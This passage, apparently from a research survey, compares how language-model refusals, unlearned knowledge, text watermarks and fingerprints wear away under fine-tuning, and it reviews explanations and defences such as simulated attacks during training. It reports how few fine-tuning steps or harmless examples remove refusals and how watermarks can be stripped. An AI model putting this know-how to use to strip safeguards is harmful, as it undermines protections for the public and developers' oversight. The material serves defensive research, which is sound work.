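| Refusals | A tendency to open some replies with a refusal | Yes, by reading replies | Ten harmful examples; ordinary instructions also do damage | 5 steps (Llama-2-7b-Chat) | Harmless data do not reliably pass refusals on |
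| Unlearned knowledge | The knowledge and a change that hides it | Yes, with questions whose answers the remover knows | Text on the subject, sometimes just Wikipedia articles | Usually 20 to 130 steps (nine methods) | A fresh student mostly doesn't inherit the knowledge |
| Filtered knowledge | Little or nothing on the subject | Yes, in the same way | The missing material | 126 steps on test questions; the model withstood up to 10,000 steps on papers | A fresh student relearns about as slowly as its teacher |
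| Trained-in text watermark | Higher probabilities for favoured tokens | Not without the key or a detector | Ordinary web text | 500 steps cut detection from 99% to 35% (Llama-2-7B) | Passes on, given enough text |
| Memorised fingerprint | A secret answer to a few odd queries | Not without the trigger | Ordinary instructions | One run on Alpaca; no training for a dishonest host | Usually lost |
| French-only watermark | Favoured tokens in one language | Not without the key | None for merging | Survived most fine-tuning; failed all twelve merging tests | A mathematics version did not pass on |
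| Noise in added output biases | Random numbers that favour some tokens | Yes, if the model had no biases before | None | No training | Probably passes on, since it affects all text |
| SpecDef | Paired layers that make training diverge | Yes, because training works again | None | No training for the published version | Does not pass on, since outputs don't change |

The amounts of fine-tuning needed to remove these properties can't be ranked against each other. The 500 steps that weakened the watermark used 8.2 million tokens, while the 126 steps that undid filtering used 756 questions, or about 76,000 tokens if a question averages 100 tokens. The criteria for success also differ, since a detection rate on 200-token texts and a score on a multiple-choice test measure different things. The 10,000 steps on papers come from an attack that failed, while most of the other figures come from attacks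 that worked.

### The case for one problem

Later training tends to overwrite whatever it does not reinforce. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions, which were not designed as an attack, weakened refusals, removed most of a green-list watermark from answers to instructions and destroyed nearly all the older fingerprints.

The remedies are also similar. Refusals last better if the fine-tuning data include refusals, and OpenMark's watermark lasted when the data carried the same watermark. Adding the original unlearning update back after fine-tuning suppressed hazardous knowledge again.

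Catastrophic forgetting is the general problem of a neural network losing its ability to do an old task as it learns a new one. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) discusses the erosion of safeguards alongside this problem and describes two common remedies: training only some of the weights, and penalising changes to weights that matter for older tasks. Both work only if the person training the model chooses to use them, so they can't stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

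Researchers have proposed at least three explanations for why safety training in particular is so easy to lose.

### Interference between gradients

New training can harm an old skill when the gradients of the new and old losses point in opposing directions, as in SEAM. Training on ordinary text directly opposes the boost that a green-list watermark gives to certain tokens. It is less obvious why training on arithmetic should make a model more willing to explain how to commit a crime.

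Simple geometry suggests that it shouldn't. Suppose refusals depend on 1,000 directions in a model with 8 billion weights. A step in a random direction would put only about one eight-millionth of its squared length into those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this is false reassurance because the path of training bends. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning error and H its Hessian, the path accelerates in the direction Hg. This can point partly into the sensitive directions even when g does not. Let γ be the size of that part and λ the curvature of the safety error. After training for time t, the weights have moved about ½γt² in the sensitive directions, and the damage is roughly

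½ λ (½ γ t²)² = λ γ² t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove this kind of growth for early training. Their main proof assumes the released model is already optimal at the safety task, and the result holds only if γ is above zero.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether examples have to conflict directly with safety training to do harm. They compared the gradients of Alpaca examples with the gradient of harmful training data, then fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 examples whose gradients matched it least. After this, 53% to 55% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples and at most 6% before fine-tuning. When they ranked the examples by a different method, the low-conflict set did more damage than the random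 set in one of the three models. Direct conflict therefore seems to worsen the damage but not to be necessary for it, which fits the theory of a bending path.

However, full fine-tuning on 100 examples also lowered the original model's MMLU score from 69% to 55%, so some of the lost refusals may reflect general damage to the model. LoRA training on 100 examples left MMLU almost unchanged, and only 2.4% of harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

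In five Llama and Qwen models, the directions in the weights that mattered for safety apparently mattered for learning in general too. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, took the difference between each model's weights before and after safety training and found its main directions. They then fine-tuned the models on data that were 80% mathematics and 20% harmful, and removed the part of the update that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but no faster than when they removed random directions, and mathematical ability fell faster. If refusals depended on a few directions of their own, users could protect them by blocking changes in those directions. The result is therefore a poor sign for methods, borrowed from research on forgetting, that block changes to the weights or directions that hold an old skill.

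### A thin wrapper over intact abilities

A different explanation starts from how little safety training changes a model. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to count letters in strings, mostly the letter *a*, then fine-tuned them to count *b*. Much of the fine-tuning data had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from models fine-tuned this way at a low learning rate made them count *a* again. Fine-tuning had left the old ability in place and added a small correction, which the researchers call a wrapper. Higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying computation as well.

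Researchers found something similar in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned several models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They compared one of these models with a control that had never seen a twist in pretraining. Both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Similarly, models tend to relearn knowledge faster if it was unlearned than if it was filtered out of their pretraining data.

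All three methods change a model's behavior without removing the ability underneath, which explains much of the table. Refusal training leaves the model able to comply, and unlearning leaves the knowledge in place. A watermark is an added behavior that the developer wants to keep, but the model can still write unmarked text.

Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had broken a model's refusals, 10 safety examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Just starting each reply with an apology cut the rate from 60% to 2% in one model and from 86% to 35% in another. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. A useful check would be to give the same 10 examples to a model that had never learned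 to refuse. If it learned just as quickly, the rapid recovery would be weak evidence that anything had survived fine-tuning.

In their most striking result, they copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the broken one, at the point where the reply begins, and this restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. The result does not establish that refusal is determined in the final layer. Almost nothing happens after that layer except the conversion of activations into token scores, so copying its activations was bound to restore most of the preference.

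### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a trained model to two springs joined end to end. One represents pretraining and the other safety training, and each spring's stiffness is the size of its dataset. When fine-tuning pulls on the pair, the softer spring stretches more:

F ∝ |D| × ΔKL

Here F is the force, |D| is the size of a dataset, and ΔKL is how far the model's outputs move away from that dataset. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and safety training 100 million, the same force would move the model 100,000 times as far from its safety training as from its pretraining.

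The formula comes from a theorem that treats language models as data compressors. The theorem assumes a particular distribution of text and, more importantly, that the model learns from all the datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and usually doesn't include the earlier data, so the theorem is at best a rough guide to what happens.

The experiments give more direct evidence. Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones, and later versions on the replies of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier replies gave a lower error in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up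 less safe, an effect Ji and colleagues call rebound. It was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this idea, arguing that the examples with the largest gradients, where the model's predictions are furthest from the training text, do most to trigger the return to earlier behaviour.

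Rebound doesn't fit the spring analogy well. The formula implies that a larger safety dataset should make a model's safety harder to change, yet the models with more safety data lost their safety faster. Elasticity does help to explain why filtering pretraining data has a lasting effect, since a pull back towards pretraining can't restore knowledge that pretraining never supplied. It also suggests that a watermark should last longer if the model learns it from the start of pretraining. In the GPT-2 experiments, this was true after fine-tuning on mathematics but not after fine-tuning on web text.

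The three explanations are compatible, and none has been shown to cover every property. Interference best explains why watermarks fade, while the wrapper explanation best fits how quickly refusals disappear and unlearned knowledge returns. Elasticity has the least direct support because its theorem doesn't describe fine-tuning as people do it.

### The case against

Someone removing refusals can see when the attack has worked and stop, but someone removing a watermark without the key can't, and has to train longer to be safe or accept some risk of detection. This difference holds only if the developer keeps both the detector and the key private. *OpenStamp* proposes that developers offer detection as an online service, which would let a spammer test each version of a model until one went undetected. Unlearning falls somewhere in between, because a person who knows no virology may not be able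 to tell whether a fluent answer is correct.

Unlearning also aims for the model to lack certain knowledge, while watermarking and refusing are things the model does. If developers filter a larger subject out of a model's training data, an attacker has to teach the model more to supply what is missing, but making a watermark more elaborate doesn't increase how much someone has to teach the model to remove it.

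The properties also differ in how often they have to work. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a fingerprint that shows in only 5% of replies to the owner's queries. If the replies are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 queries is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, then by the same calculation someone who tries 100 times has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A 95% success rate is more than enough for the owner of a fingerprint but far too low for a safeguard. Text watermarks are closer to safeguards, because their purpose, as Gloaguen and colleagues describe it, is to protect every output of the model.

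Treating watermarks, refusals and unlearning as one problem works fairly well for ordinary users who fine-tune a model without wanting to remove anything. It works much less well for attackers, who differ in what they can see, what data they need and how often they have to succeed.

### Longer and earlier training

This lesson has worked for watermarks, with more marked text, and for missing knowledge, with DETER's suppression throughout pretraining, though only in small models.

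For refusals, the evidence conflicts. Ji and colleagues found that more safety training led to a faster collapse. Guo and colleagues compared extra safety training on 256 examples and on about 10,000, then fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples:

| Extra safety examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 256 | 85.7% | 72.4% |
| About 10,000 | 59.6% | 67.5% |

The figures are the share of harmful requests that succeeded. In both models, fewer requests succeeded with the larger set than with the smaller one, but in Qwen more succeeded with either set than with no extra training. Even the lowest figure would be too high for a safeguard. These results come from two random seeds, so the differences may partly be chance.

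All of this training came after pretraining. Refusals might last longer if a model were trained on them from the start of pretraining, but this is conjecture. The closest evidence is discouraging, because a small chat model pretrained on text without toxic content was only slightly safer after harmful fine-tuning.

### Simulated attacks during training

Researchers have built defences for refusals, unlearning and watermarks by simulating changes to the model, and in each case the defence worked best against changes like those it had simulated. For refusals, longer simulations helped. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports that its defence, PATCHER, gave no robust protection when the simulated attacks were limited to 50 steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as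 long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and defence ran in parallel.

OpenMark simulates a single step of fine-tuning to protect a watermark, and Scharff and colleagues' method simulates a merge. Scharff and colleagues suggest that their approach reliably makes watermarks survive later changes in general. Their results support this for merging, but after fine-tuning on German their watermark did little better than the standard one.

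Simulated attacks of many steps remain future work for watermarks. PATCHER's method of reusing each attack could reduce the computation enough to make them practical, and developers already have plenty of the web text that does the most damage, but it is conjecture that this would work. PATCHER helped much less when the real attack used a different dataset from the simulated one, and people fine-tune open models on almost every subject.

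Simulating merging during training might be easier to transfer. It has already strengthened trained-in green-list watermarks. The French-only watermark is of this kind and failed every merging test, so training it this way is an obvious experiment, but the benefit is still conjecture.

### Restricting the property to one domain

Limiting a watermark to French made it last longer. This restriction suits a fingerprint but not a general text watermark, because spammers could avoid the watermark by writing in another language.

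Refusals and unlearning already apply only to certain subjects, yet harmless fine-tuning still weakens them, so a narrow domain is not enough to protect a property. This may be because harmless examples teach a model to begin its replies by complying, and compliant replies to harmful requests begin the same way. English text has no comparable effect on a watermark's preference for certain French tokens. This explanation is conjecture, and nobody has shown that narrower refusals would last longer than broad ones.

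### Secret keys

Secrecy helps protect a property when someone must know the secret to remove that property, as with a backdoor's trigger. It helps less with a text watermark, because ordinary training can wear the watermark away even if no one knows the secret.

This lesson probably doesn't carry over to safeguards. A refusal has to respond to requests that the attacker writes, so the attacker always has the examples needed to train it away. A developer could make a model give hazardous answers only after a secret password, but the ability would still be in the weights, so an attacker could fine-tune the model to answer without the password. A secret could protect a safeguard only if the model lacked the ability and the attacker needed the secret to supply it.

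### Adaptive evaluation

The most useful lesson so far is to test with more varied attacks, which exposed weaknesses in refusals, unlearning and fingerprints that the original tests had missed. Lee and colleagues varied the attacks on their own unlearned models.

Watermark research has adopted less of this. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the most common ways of changing a model, which is sensible for measuring whether a mark survives ordinary use but does not reveal the easiest way to remove it. Researchers could apply TamperBench's search over attack settings to watermarks with few changes. The tester should use the secret key to choose among the results, even though a real attacker would lack it, because the goal is to measure the least effort that any attack needs to remove the mark. Such a search has found much easier attacks on other properties, but it is conjecture that it would do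 the same for watermarks.

Tests for hidden knowledge might also help owners detect marks that have faded. Deeb and Roger showed that training a model on some forgotten facts can bring back others. An owner with a suspect model's weights could similarly train it on part of a fingerprint and check whether the rest returned faster than in an unrelated model. This is also conjecture, and the comparison would be essential because enough training can teach a fingerprint to any model.

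### Distilling into fresh weights

Starting a student model from fresh weights clearly helped unlearning. The closest test for watermarks is the GPT-2 model that learned from a watermarked teacher from the start, and its results were mixed.

Nobody appears to have tested whether refusals last longer in a student that starts from random weights. There is reason to doubt that they would, because a refusing teacher still predicts the later words of a harmful answer much as a model never trained to refuse would. A student that imitates the teacher on ordinary pretraining text could therefore learn the same abilities. Unlearning the hazardous knowledge before distillation might prevent this, but the student would then be safer because it lacked the knowledge, whether or not its refusals survived.
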